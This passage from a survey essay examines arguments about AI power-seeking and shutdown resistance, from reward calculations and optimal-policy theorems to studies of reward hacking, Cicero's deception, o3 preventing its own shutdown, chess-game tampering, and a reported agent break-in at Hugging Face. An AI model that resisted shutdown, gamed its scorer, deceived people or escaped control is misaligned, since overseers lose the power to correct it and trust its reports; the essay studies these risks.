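More of these premises are explicit in later versions of the argument. *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of how AI might cause a catastrophe, summarises Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Carlsmith assumes systems that make and carry out plans using models of the world, and that are "strategically aware", meaning that they model the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. He does not require a literal planning algorithm. His estimates for six linked claims multiply to about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, which he would raise a little because a catastrophe could also happen in ways the six claims leave out.

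Another argument in the survey, by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, shows where each premise is used. Shah's idealised program is a wrapper mind that considers every possible plan. Suppose it scores each plan by how many paperclips would result. Printing the nonsense word "xpiqn" for ever adds no paperclips. Ordering paperclips with money from the designers' bank account adds a million before the designers notice and turn the program off. A third plan is to behave well while secretly looking for security flaws, then copy itself to other data centres, make sure nobody can turn it off, and only then make paperclips. This adds an astronomical number, so the program chooses it.

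Shah calls a measure "resource-unbounded" if an agent with far more resources could score far higher on it. The number of paperclips is such a measure, but whether White has won this game of chess is not. One objection in the survey is that the third plan is much more complicated than the other two, so a real program might never come up with it. Shah's idealised program avoids this by listing every plan, which no real planner can do.

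### When disabling the switch pays

A small calculation shows how the incentive depends on the premises. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, and its operators will switch it off after three steps. It can instead spend the first step disabling the switch. That step earns nothing, but the agent then earns 1 per step for ever. The returns from complying and from disabling the switch are

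$$\underbrace{1 + \gamma + \gamma^2}_{\text{comply}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}}_{\text{disable}}$$

| Discount factor γ | Return from complying | Return from disabling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 0.68 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 2.97 | 99 |

The two returns are equal when γ³ + γ = 1, which gives a γ of about 0.68. The agent complies if γ is below that and disables the switch if it is above. The reward function has no term for survival, so a patient agent disables the switch only because it can't earn rewards once it has been shut down.

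If we remove the switch from the agent's world model but keep its goal, planner and discount factor of 0.9, the model predicts that carrying on working will earn a reward of 1 per step forever, which has a discounted value of 10. In this model, disabling the switch only wastes a step, so its value is 9. The agent therefore carries on working, and its operators switch it off after three steps. It no longer has an incentive to resist because it can't predict being switched off.

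Changing the other premises has similar effects. If the agent adds up rewards only over a fixed number of steps, with γ still at 0.9, it complies when it plans four steps ahead and disables the switch when it plans five. A value function at the end of each imagined sequence could remove this limit, but only if it had been trained to predict that an agent with a disabled switch keeps receiving rewards. If the task ends after three steps regardless of what the agent does, disabling the switch brings 1.71 and complying brings 2.71, so the agent complies. If a rule removes "disable the switch" from the list of actions, the agent complies whatever its discount factor, unless it finds another action with the same effect.

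The attempt might also fail. Suppose the agent then loses only the first step's reward, and the operators still switch it off at the planned time. At a discount factor of 0.9, trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 14%. At 0.99, just over 1% is enough. An agent that gives heavy weight to distant rewards would try even when success is very unlikely, unless its designers can attach a large penalty to failure.

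### The premises in AlphaZero, MuZero and Dreamer

AlphaZero chooses moves by their predicted consequences, and its search produces instrumental goals. Its score depends only on the result of the game, but a strong chess program usually protects its queen. This is a form of instrumental convergence, because a queen helps with nearly every way of winning and most ways of saving a draw.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a program's goal has meaning only within the search space for which people defined it, so a chess program with more computing power could not start looking for ways to win outside chess. This is true of AlphaZero. Its search tree contains only legal moves, so it can't consider an off switch, and a longer search only examines more chess. Extra computing power would make AlphaZero more likely to win, so it is an instrumental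 value by Bostrom's definition, but AlphaZero can't get more of it by making legal moves. The score also covers only the current game, so being able to play again tomorrow wouldn't raise it.

Responsible Intelligent Systems calls the idea of a chess program leaving its search space "impossible by definition", then considers the reply about programs with a wider search space. Omohundro's robot is such a program. It can buy books and hire tutors, so its world model must include shops, money and other people. The two sides are partly describing different machines, and AlphaZero is more like the chess program that can't leave its search space.

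MuZero is not restricted by such a definition, because its model learns whatever improves its predictions, and that could include a switch. Suppose a game sometimes stopped early, and pulling a certain lever prevented this. If MuZero pulled the lever by chance during training and then earned more points, its model could learn the connection and its planner could use it. MuZero would not need a concept of itself or of an overseer to do this. Without such experience, MuZero is probably like the agent whose model lacks the switch, because Jinke He and colleagues found that its predictions are worst for behaviour it has rarely tried. The classic arguments, however, concern an agent that works out how to escape its operators without having practised it.

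DreamerV3's model predicts whether the episode will continue. In a game where death ends the episode, imagined runs that end early miss the later rewards, so training inside the model favours staying alive. It would also favour avoiding shutdown if shutdown ended the episode and the model had learned what caused it. The trained agent might then use a way of avoiding shutdown that it had learned in training, but it wouldn't devise a new one by search if the operators installed a different switch.

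The discount factor affects shutdown avoidance and resource gathering differently. At 0.997, which MuZero uses for Atari games, disabling the switch in the example is worth about 332 and complying about 3. But for Dreamer 4, which has the same discount factor, a reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of an immediate one. An agent like this could have a strong reason to prevent an imminent shutdown but almost no reason to spend a day acquiring money.

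| Premise | AlphaZero | MuZero | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable goal that more time or resources would serve | Fixed rule for who has won; covers one game | Trained predictions of reward and value, fixed once training stops | Contained in the policy network, fixed once training stops |
| Choice by predicted consequences | Yes | Yes | In training only |
| Model of itself, overseers and switch | No | Only what affected its rewards in training | Only what appeared in its experience |
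| Long horizon | To the end of the game | Limited by the discount factor in Atari | Limited by the discount factor |
| Means of gaining power | Legal moves | Moves and game controls | Controls of the game or simulated robot |
| No overriding constraint | None beyond the rules of the game | None built in | None built in |

People are safe from these agents mostly because the agents' worlds are so limited. Of the six premises, AlphaZero and MuZero meet the one about choosing actions by their consequences because they are designed to, and the one about having no constraints because nobody added any. A board game has no overseer and no outside world in which to gain power. But developers could connect a similar planner to a much broader world model, and Byrnes describes what he thinks would happen if they did.

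### Byrnes's misaligned planning agent

In his 2021 essay *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes expects the first AGI to be a model-based reinforcement learning agent with a planner, a world model and a value function. He considers this a natural extension of agents like MuZero and thinks the human brain works in roughly the same way. The agent's designers would build it to make plans and judge them by their results, so he does not need to ask whether it would be goal-directed.

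Byrnes's agent differs from MuZero in two main ways. Its world model is open-ended, so it keeps acquiring new concepts, as people do. All its trained parts also continue to learn after its developers release it. Byrnes argues that without this continued learning, the agent couldn't pick up an idea in conversation and use it from then on, or break a problem into parts. For example, if the agent is trying to invent a better microscope and its planner finds that a smaller laser would make this possible, the value function has to start assigning value to smaller lasers.

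These two features supply the premises that are missing in a board game. An agent that learns from reading and conversation can learn that it has operators, a reward function and an off switch. It can also value things that its reward function has never scored. Byrnes points out that a person can like or dislike the idea of brain surgery that would change what gives them pleasure, even though they have never had such surgery.

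Byrnes gives several reasons why the value function would probably not match what the designers wanted. The same history of rewards can fit different goals. An agent that loses reward whenever somebody catches it lying might learn to avoid lying, or to avoid getting caught. The agent can also credit the wrong cause, like a woman who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she was in love when she had the flu. Its desires may conflict, and one may suppress another, as when a person on a diet waits until they aren't hungry to throw out their sweets. New ideas can also change old values. He imagines an agent that is helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, decides that everything is conscious, and stops valuing human lives above those of ants.

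Simple systems have already learned unintended goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes an agent that was penalised for every dry tomato plant it could see, and put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad, a philosopher sceptical of the risk arguments, argues that no known example comes close to the misalignment that a catastrophe would require, and that many of the examples depend on very simple systems.

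Byrnes thinks that most unintended goals would lead to instrumental convergence. A word picked at random from the dictionary probably names something an agent could produce more of, or make more certain, without limit. Suppose a programmer who cares about climate change wants an agent to do whatever the programmer wants. The agent should then work on climate change only as long as the programmer wishes. If training goes slightly wrong, the agent may come to value solving climate change for its own sake, which would give it a reason to resist a programmer who tried to stop it.

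The rest of the threat model is about people. Byrnes assumes that more and more groups will be able to train such agents, that nobody will have proved that they can't be made safe, that there will be no easy and safe way to test a proposed control method, and that no safer design will be ready in time. He expects a series of worsening accidents, and possibly human extinction, if misaligned agents copy themselves across the internet.

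Byrnes's agent doesn't satisfy one of the classic premises, since its goals change as it learns. Byrnes doesn't think this makes it safe. A single desire that conflicts with correction might be enough to make it unsafe, if the agent uses its plans to protect that desire and weaken the others. Omohundro similarly expected self-improving systems to clarify their goals and turn them into utility functions. On both accounts, a stable goal could result from the agent's planning, so the agent wouldn't need to start with one. This is possible, but a desire to accept correction might win instead, or the agent might be too inconsistent to carry out a long plan.

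A commenter on the essay doubted that developers would let an agent keep learning after its release. The commenter argued that reinforcement learning had moved towards training on stored data, and that large language models had shown that a system trained on enough variety could pick up new tasks without changing its weights. Byrnes replied that it was hard to know. If the commenter is right, the agent may still learn about its operators and its switch from the training data, so the premise about the world model can hold even if the premise about continued learning fails.

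### Theorems about optimal policies

Byrnes's argument depends on a particular agent design, but the theorems that Turner and four colleagues published in 2021 apply to any agent that acts optimally, whether it uses a planner, a policy network or a table. Thorstad explains the theorems in detail before criticising them.

The theorems concern Markov decision processes with a finite number of states. In a slightly simplified form, the *power* of a state $s$ is

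$$\text{Power}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[\, V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s) \,\big]$$

$R$ is a reward function, and $V^*_R$ is the return that the best policy for $R$ would obtain from $s$. $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts the reward for being in $s$ now, since power should measure only what the agent can still bring about. The fraction in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. A state therefore has high power if an agent starting there could do well under many different reward functions.

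Suppose an agent can either enter a state called Off and stay there for ever, or enter a room through state A. Inside the room it can move freely between A, B and C, or stay in any of them. The rewards for Off, A, B and C are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and all 24 orders are equally likely. A very patient agent goes to the state with reward 4. That state is Off in 6 of the 24 orders, so the agent shuts itself down in those 6 and stays on in the other 18. An agent that cares about almost nothing beyond the next step compares only Off and A, so it shuts itself down in half of the orders.

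The power of Off is 2.5, the average of the four numbers. For a patient agent, the power of A is close to 3.75, because the best of three states is worth 4 in three-quarters of cases and 3 in the rest.

Turner and colleagues' theorems generalise this example. If the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of the futures available from another, the first state has at least as much power under "most" reward functions. If the agent also can't reach either set of futures by a different action, moving towards the larger set is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if one starts from any reward function and swaps the rewards between states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting reward functions favour the state with more options as favour the other. Such models usually represent shutdown as a state that the agent can't leave, so optimal policies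 tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues therefore conjecture that optimal policies for patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

The theorems replace some of the six premises and keep others. They describe what an optimal policy would do, however the agent arrives at it, so they need no planner or goal component. But they do require the shutdown state to be part of the decision problem, and that premise fails for AlphaZero. They also don't show whether training would produce an optimal policy. MuZero and DreamerV3 learn approximate policies for one reward function that their designers choose, and they would need some experience of a shutdown switch to learn to behave optimally around it.

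### What the theorems predict

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 examine whether such results help to predict the behaviour of real systems. Thorstad begins with a gap in Bostrom's thesis. An agent will not necessarily pursue something that would help it achieve its goals, let alone pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many agents would pursue power even if doing so would permanently disempower humanity.

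In his view, the theorems don't do this. They show that agents will tend to keep their options open, which an agent could do in order to help humanity or save the whales. Resistance to shutdown becomes dangerous when the agent is already doing something harmful, and the theorems don't show that it would be doing harm. This objection is sound, but operators might still be unable to correct an agent whose goal turned out to be wrong.

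His second objection is that counting options is too easy to manipulate. Suppose a designer replaces Off with "Dreamland", a set of five connected states in which the agent only counts sheep and from which it can't return. The example above would then have eight states, and if all orders of eight different rewards were equally likely, a patient agent would prefer Dreamland in five-eighths of cases. If real agents behaved like this, designers could make them safe by offering them Dreamland. If they don't, because an intelligent agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then the number of states isn't a good guide to what the agent would value.

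Thorstad's third objection is to swapping rewards. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, whatever it would have done if its values were rearranged. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping these two values would make him a robber, but his upbringing didn't come close to making him one. Likewise, training doesn't assign values to states at random.

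This last objection is the most important one for planning agents. The goal of a PETS agent is whatever reward function its designers supply, and the goal of V-JEPA 2-AC is a picture chosen by its user. To predict how often such agents would resist shutdown, we would need to know which goals people actually give them and how the errors in trained value functions are distributed. Byrnes's remark about random words in the dictionary is a guess about this distribution, and a count of rearranged rewards doesn't provide evidence for or against that guess.

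Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea in a more general setting. Turner and colleagues' theorems assume that an agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, whereas Tarsney assumes only that it maximises expected utility in a finite tree of choices and chance events, with any utility function over the final outcomes. He represents ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing that function at random, without favouring any outcome over another. He concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal in this setting, but that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power.

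For example, suppose a robot can enter a workshop, where it could build a chair or a table, or a kitchen, where it could make soup or bread. Each room offers something the other doesn't, so we can't predict which one a robot with unknown goals would choose. A building that contained both rooms would give the robot at least as good a choice, whatever its goals were. For this reason, Tarsney finds that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. The environments of AlphaZero, MuZero and Dreamer contain no option of this kind. Tarsney is also unsure how much weight to give the whole argument for catastrophe, partly because eliminating unwanted tendencies from AI agents may not be hard.

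Two other philosophers are more doubtful about power-seeking. Dmitri Gallow also finds a tendency to preserve options, but Thorstad reports that he argues disempowering people might close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. Nathaniel Sharadin argues that seeking extreme power doesn't generally serve a goal better than seeking a moderate amount.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (*Misalignment or misuse?*, 2025) reply to Sharadin that how useful power is to an agent depends on its goal. An agent that wants to have fun tonight has little use for control of a continent, but one that wants to maximise pleasure, with no limit in time or space, could always use more power. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build agents with open-ended goals. Power might not be the most effective means to a goal, but an agent that can do many things at once could pursue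 it alongside better ones. They also think that a vastly superior agent would give up very little by taking power. This last point assumes that effective means of gaining power exist, which is one of the six premises and needs its own evidence.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also consider the objection that a trained agent may be a collection of competing habits that doesn't consistently maximise anything. They answer that such an agent could still learn to plan, as the Sokoban agents did, and that an agent able to plan should recognise the value of power. But planning alone is not enough, since AlphaZero plans better than any person at chess and has no reason to seek power over anyone. They are writing about AGI, which they define as surpassing people in virtually every kind of thinking, and which would therefore have a world model that includes people, computers and off switches.

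## The same premises applied to language models

AlphaZero plans very well but has no information about anything beyond its board. A language model has been trained on text about people, companies, off switches and the AI risk arguments themselves, but its program contains neither a planner nor a rule that ranks outcomes. The classic arguments rest on six premises, and different ones fail for the two kinds of system. Which ones fail for a particular language model also depends on how developers have trained the network and what they have built around it.

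### Four kinds of system

A *next-word predictor* is a language model that has only been pre-trained. Its training text doesn't change in response to its predictions, so training never reinforces a token because of what the token led to. The predictor can write a convincing speech for a character who plans to conquer the world, and then write the hero's reply, because both are likely continuations of the story.

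A *reasoning model* has had further training by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In simplified form, it maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, f(y, y^*) \,\big]$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ is the model's whole response and $f$ is the checker, which compares the response with the correct answer $y^*$. A single reward can cover thousands of tokens, so training can reinforce an early step for what it made possible later. These models often write out an approach, notice that it fails and try another, which is a kind of planning in text.

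A language-model agent may work on a task for hours. It can act on its general knowledge about computers and AI developers, and it can often inspect the machine it is working on.

Developers can also join a language model to an explicit search. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning*, describe Meta's Cicero. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously. Cicero predicts what the other players will do from the position and the conversation, plans its own moves, and uses a language model to write messages that fit the plan. Roughly, its planner picks the action with the highest score

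$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a)$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the expected value of the action, $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a human player would choose it, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to resembling human play. Suppose a cautious move has $Q = 0.3$ and $\tau = 0.9$, and a bold move has $Q = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.1$. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the bold move scores 0.38 and the cautious move scores 0.29. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the bold move scores 0.04 and the cautious move scores 0.28, so the planner chooses the cautious move.

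Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero averaged more than twice the score of its human opponents. Its designers had tried to make it honest, but *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which it promised to protect England after agreeing with Germany to attack it.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical proofs. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. A transformer proposes steps and estimates how promising each unfinished proof is, and a tree search like AlphaZero's explores the proposals. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

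| Premise | Next-word predictor | Reasoning model | Language-model agent | Model with explicit search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable goal that more time or resources would serve | None beyond continuing the text | Tendency to reach answers that pass a check | Task in the prompt, plus trained tendencies | Success in one game or proof |
| Choice by predicted consequences | No | Sometimes, in written reasoning | Often, in written plans | Yes, by design |
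| Model of itself, overseers and switch | General knowledge from text | General knowledge from text | The same, plus what it learns about its own machine | None that the planner uses |
| Long horizon | Next token | One answer | One task, sometimes hours long | One game or proof |
| Means of gaining power | Text that people may act on | Text that people may act on | Files, code and any network it can reach | Game moves and messages, or proof steps |
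| No overriding constraint | No trained refusals | Trained refusals | Trained refusals, instructions and limits on access | Preference for human-like play in Cicero |

The language-model agent comes closest to meeting all six premises, although nobody designed a planner into it. Cicero and AlphaProof have planners, but like AlphaZero they can each act only within a small world.

### Why the arguments might fit planners better

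The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language-model agents make a catastrophe much less likely. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town in which each character is a program that stores its observations, goals and plans as English sentences. A language model reads the important ones and writes a plan for the day. One character, Sam Moore, started the day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it persuading his neighbours to vote for him.

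Language-model agents get their goals in words, whereas a reinforcement learning agent gets them through a reward function that may be badly chosen. In one experiment, engineers wanted an agent to stack a red brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent turned the red brick upside down instead. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language-model agent told to stack the bricks would know that turning one over doesn't count as stacking. People can also read a language-model agent's stored plans and disable it if they find a plan to seize power.

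To illustrate the effect on risk, they start from four of Carlsmith's estimates, which multiply to about a 10% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives (0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95). They think language-model agents should lower the first three numbers. Large reductions bring the chance down to about 0.05% (0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95), and more modest ones to about 1.9%.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that the language model might have goals of its own and slip them into the plans. They think this unlikely because nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent. This assumption doesn't describe current agents well, because developers commonly tell a model which tools it has and train it by reinforcement learning on tasks that use such tools. The reward function then once again influences the plan, along with the sentence that states the goal.

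Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend systems trained only to imitate people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A program that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and an advanced imitator should imitate people well.

An opponent could reply that a planner might form inside the imitator. Predicting people well may require deciding what to think about, so some part of the network might come to pursue accurate prediction. Controlling the world would help with that goal, as it would with most others. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a part would need a model of what its own choices do. In the simpler model, a choice affects only the computation that produces the next prediction. In a more complex one, it also affects the outside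 world through the physical computer. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, so the hidden planner has little reason to give the complex one much weight.

Knowing a great deal about the Earth doesn't remove the difference, because the planner has to predict the results of choices it might make but doesn't, and a description of the Earth covers only what actually happens. On this account, the hidden planner is like the agent whose world model leaves out its off switch. It has no incentive to interfere with the outside world because it doesn't represent itself as able to.

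They use a similar argument against the stranger possibility that a predictor comes to believe intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data and will one day insert a harmful "mistake". The predictor could explain the same data more simply without the beings.

These arguments apply much better to next-word predictors than to agents. When an agent runs a command, the result becomes part of its input, so it has constant evidence that its outputs affect a computer. Reinforcement learning also rewards it for results, including those it reaches in ways no person would.

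Two of Cohen's other works attribute the danger to long-term planning. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he reserves the term "dangerous AI" for very advanced agents that plan over the long term using a learned model of the real world, and treats imitations of humans separately. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that long-term planning agents in general, including those trained without reinforcement learning, have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. They think tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency in sufficiently capable agents, because an agent that recognised a test could behave well until it was over. They therefore propose that governments forbid developers to build such agents and strictly control the resources needed to do so. A language-model agent that planned far enough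 ahead would presumably raise the same concern as a successor to MuZero.

Byrnes says next-word predictors are easier to predict than AlphaZero. Given the start of an ordinary web page, a next-word predictor will probably continue it in the usual way, whereas people have almost no idea what AlphaZero will play in most interesting positions. When its predecessor AlphaGo played its 37th move in an important match, live commentators thought it was a mistake, but it turned out to be pivotal. Byrnes thinks this difference comes from how the systems learn. Nobody can give a reinforcement learning agent the correct action for each situation, so it has to explore, and it may find actions that nobody expected.

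We can predict that AlphaZero will beat almost anyone, even when we can't predict its moves. If a planner this strong had a harmful goal in the real world, people might likewise foresee the result but not the steps. Byrnes expects language models to raise new problems too if developers make reinforcement learning a much larger part of their training. Reasoning models have already moved in that direction.

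### Planning without a planner

Branwen thinks that any sufficiently capable system will plan, whatever its architecture. He can't see how a system could be superhuman at programming, mathematics and long-term strategy without modelling the world and searching for good actions. A purely reactive agent would have to learn separate responses to every person it dealt with. Learning how people behave in general and planning with that knowledge is far more efficient. Deceiving people would then take no special ability, since an agent that can manage a team or play poker already models what others know and want.

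He also expects a capable agent to keep planning for as long as more planning is worthwhile. An action that looks unpromising may be worth examining if it has a one in a thousand chance of being much better than the usual one. The more an agent plans, the further its behaviour can move from the habits it started with. But this argument supports only the premise about choosing actions by their consequences, because a system might plan very well for whatever task it was given and have no goal that lasted beyond the task.

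Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung similarly point out that model-free training, the usual kind for reasoning models, can still produce a network that plans, as it did in Sokoban. They add that even an agent that can't plan might seek power. Training selects useful habits, and gathering resources may be one of them. How often this happens depends on whether such habits earned reward in training, which we can't determine by argument alone.

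### Do language models have a stable ranking of outcomes?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for the fixed ranking of outcomes that a utility maximiser needs. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them, varying the order in which the two appeared. To turn the choices into utilities, they assumed that the utility of each outcome $x$ varies from one choice to the next around an average $\mu_x$, with standard deviation $\sigma_x$:

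$$p_{xy} = \Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

Here $p_{xy}$ is the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$, and $\Phi$ converts the scaled difference $d$ into a probability using the normal distribution. If $x$ averages one unit above $y$ and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose $x$ about 76% of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. They also rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would make a quarter of all triples circular, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Their utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utility of the possible results, which expected-utility theory requires them to equal.

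Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models assigned lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed, which resembles Bostrom's goal preservation. They note that this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes. Most larger models also assigned low utility to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power. In choices between $1,000 now and more money later, GPT-4o discounted the future along a hyperbolic curve, as people tend to. This gives more weight to distant rewards than the constant discount factor in MuZero. If a reward in one year were worth 45% of an immediate one under both methods, a reward in five years would be worth 14% under a simple hyperbolic curve and 2% under a constant discount factor.

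Later studies cast doubt on how much of this amounts to having goals. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote three weaker and three stronger variations of 100 of the original statements, then had models compare all seven versions of each with 30 other statements. A model that prefers a programme vaccinating 1,000 children to a new public library should prefer one vaccinating 2,000 at least as strongly. GPT-5.4 chose consistently across all seven versions in 41.3% of comparisons, and in 58.6% when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4-Mini did better both times, with 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence didn't simply increase with model size. The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the sequence counts as failure.

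In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first confirmed that seven models had coherent rankings, which predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant proposals, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Some prompts used an outcome the model had ranked high, and others used one it had ranked low. Other language models judged the texts without seeing the promises.

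| Comparison | Share of decided comparisons won by the first text |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against disliked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for special effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and the second shows that the models could write better when asked. Harmful outcomes did make the writing worse, so the consequences of the work can affect its quality. But the models' own rankings, which included lives saved in different countries, had no detectable effect.

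In the terms used earlier for a goal component, these models encode a ranking of outcomes but don't seem to use it when they decide how well to do a task. Similarly, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences estimated from a model's choices between actions with uncertain results describe its later actions much better than its stated preferences do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also found that models differ from one another when they act freely as agents, whereas Mazeika and colleagues had found that the stated rankings of larger models converge.

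### Does reinforcement learning increase instrumental behaviour?

If the classic arguments are right about optimisation, training a model harder towards a goal might make it pursue instrumental goals more often. Yufei He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks in which a model could propose actions such as evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behaviour. They reported higher rates of this behaviour in models trained heavily with reinforcement learning than in models trained mainly on human feedback. The two groups also differed in other ways, since they included models from different companies.

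*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) avoids this difficulty by following one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers have released copies from many stages of its training. In one task, the model is in charge of a team with a sick member and a boss who cares only about results, and it has to write the day's report. Another language model then judges whether the response shows the instrumental behaviour.

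| Stage of training | Tasks with an instrumental response | Share of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 19 | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred answers | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 9 | 11.8% |

Most of the early rise came before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards began. The increase from then to step 200 was only six tasks, well within the margin of error, while the later fall was much larger. A 32-billion-parameter version of the model also ended lower than it started, at 22.4% compared with 35.5%. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that gathering resources or deceiving anyone does little to help a model pass a checker for mathematics or code, so this training may narrow its behaviour towards solving problems.

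The evidence is limited to one family of models. A second judge agreed with the first on 69% of responses on average and on only 55% at the peak, so the exact rates are uncertain. The researchers also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens. Reasoning models often write more than that before they answer, and an instrumental plan is less likely to appear in a truncated response. The benchmark records what a model writes about an imagined situation, where none of its proposals can be carried out.

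### What agents do when they can act

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, looked for *reward hacking*, or illegitimate attempts to get a high score, in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did this in about 30% of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in below 1% of runs on a larger set of software tasks. METR attributes much of the difference to whether the agent could see the code that computed its score. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it said no all ten times. So a model can understand an instruction in the way Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect and still do something else.

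In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told language-model agents to win against a powerful chess engine, a goal like that of Omohundro's robot, and gave them access to the computer running the game. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 often tampered with the game without any prompting. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had less training in reasoning, did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. These models all play chess far worse than AlphaZero, but they could consider ways of winning other than chess moves.

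In 2025, Palisade Research asked agents to solve simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. In the first experiments, o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the prompt also told it to allow the shutdown, o3 still prevented it in 7 of 100. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, extended the test to more models and found that the rates depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, reaching up to 97% under some prompts.

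These agents had unfinished work, so the classic explanation fits, but they may have been weighing two conflicting instructions. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) found that the resistance disappeared when they told the agents clearly that the shutdown took priority over the remaining problems. A utility maximiser that valued only solved problems would have kept resisting despite the clarification.

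A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's independent investigation and OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* both appeared in August. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, which seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked. The evaluation called for hacking skills, so the incident doesn't show how often agents would do this during ordinary work. The agents' motives are also hard to judge because a model's written reasoning may not accurately represent its internal computation, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note about earlier cases.

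Cohen's argument nevertheless gives a reason to expect language-model agents to take an interest in the scorer. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he imagines an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must treat reward as evidence about what counts as success, test its guesses, and act on the best one. Cohen expects an agent that learned this strategy to apply it elsewhere. Developers train language-model agents on many tasks with different checkers, which could teach them a similar strategy even if they have no built-in planner.

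### Two senses of "apply more directly"

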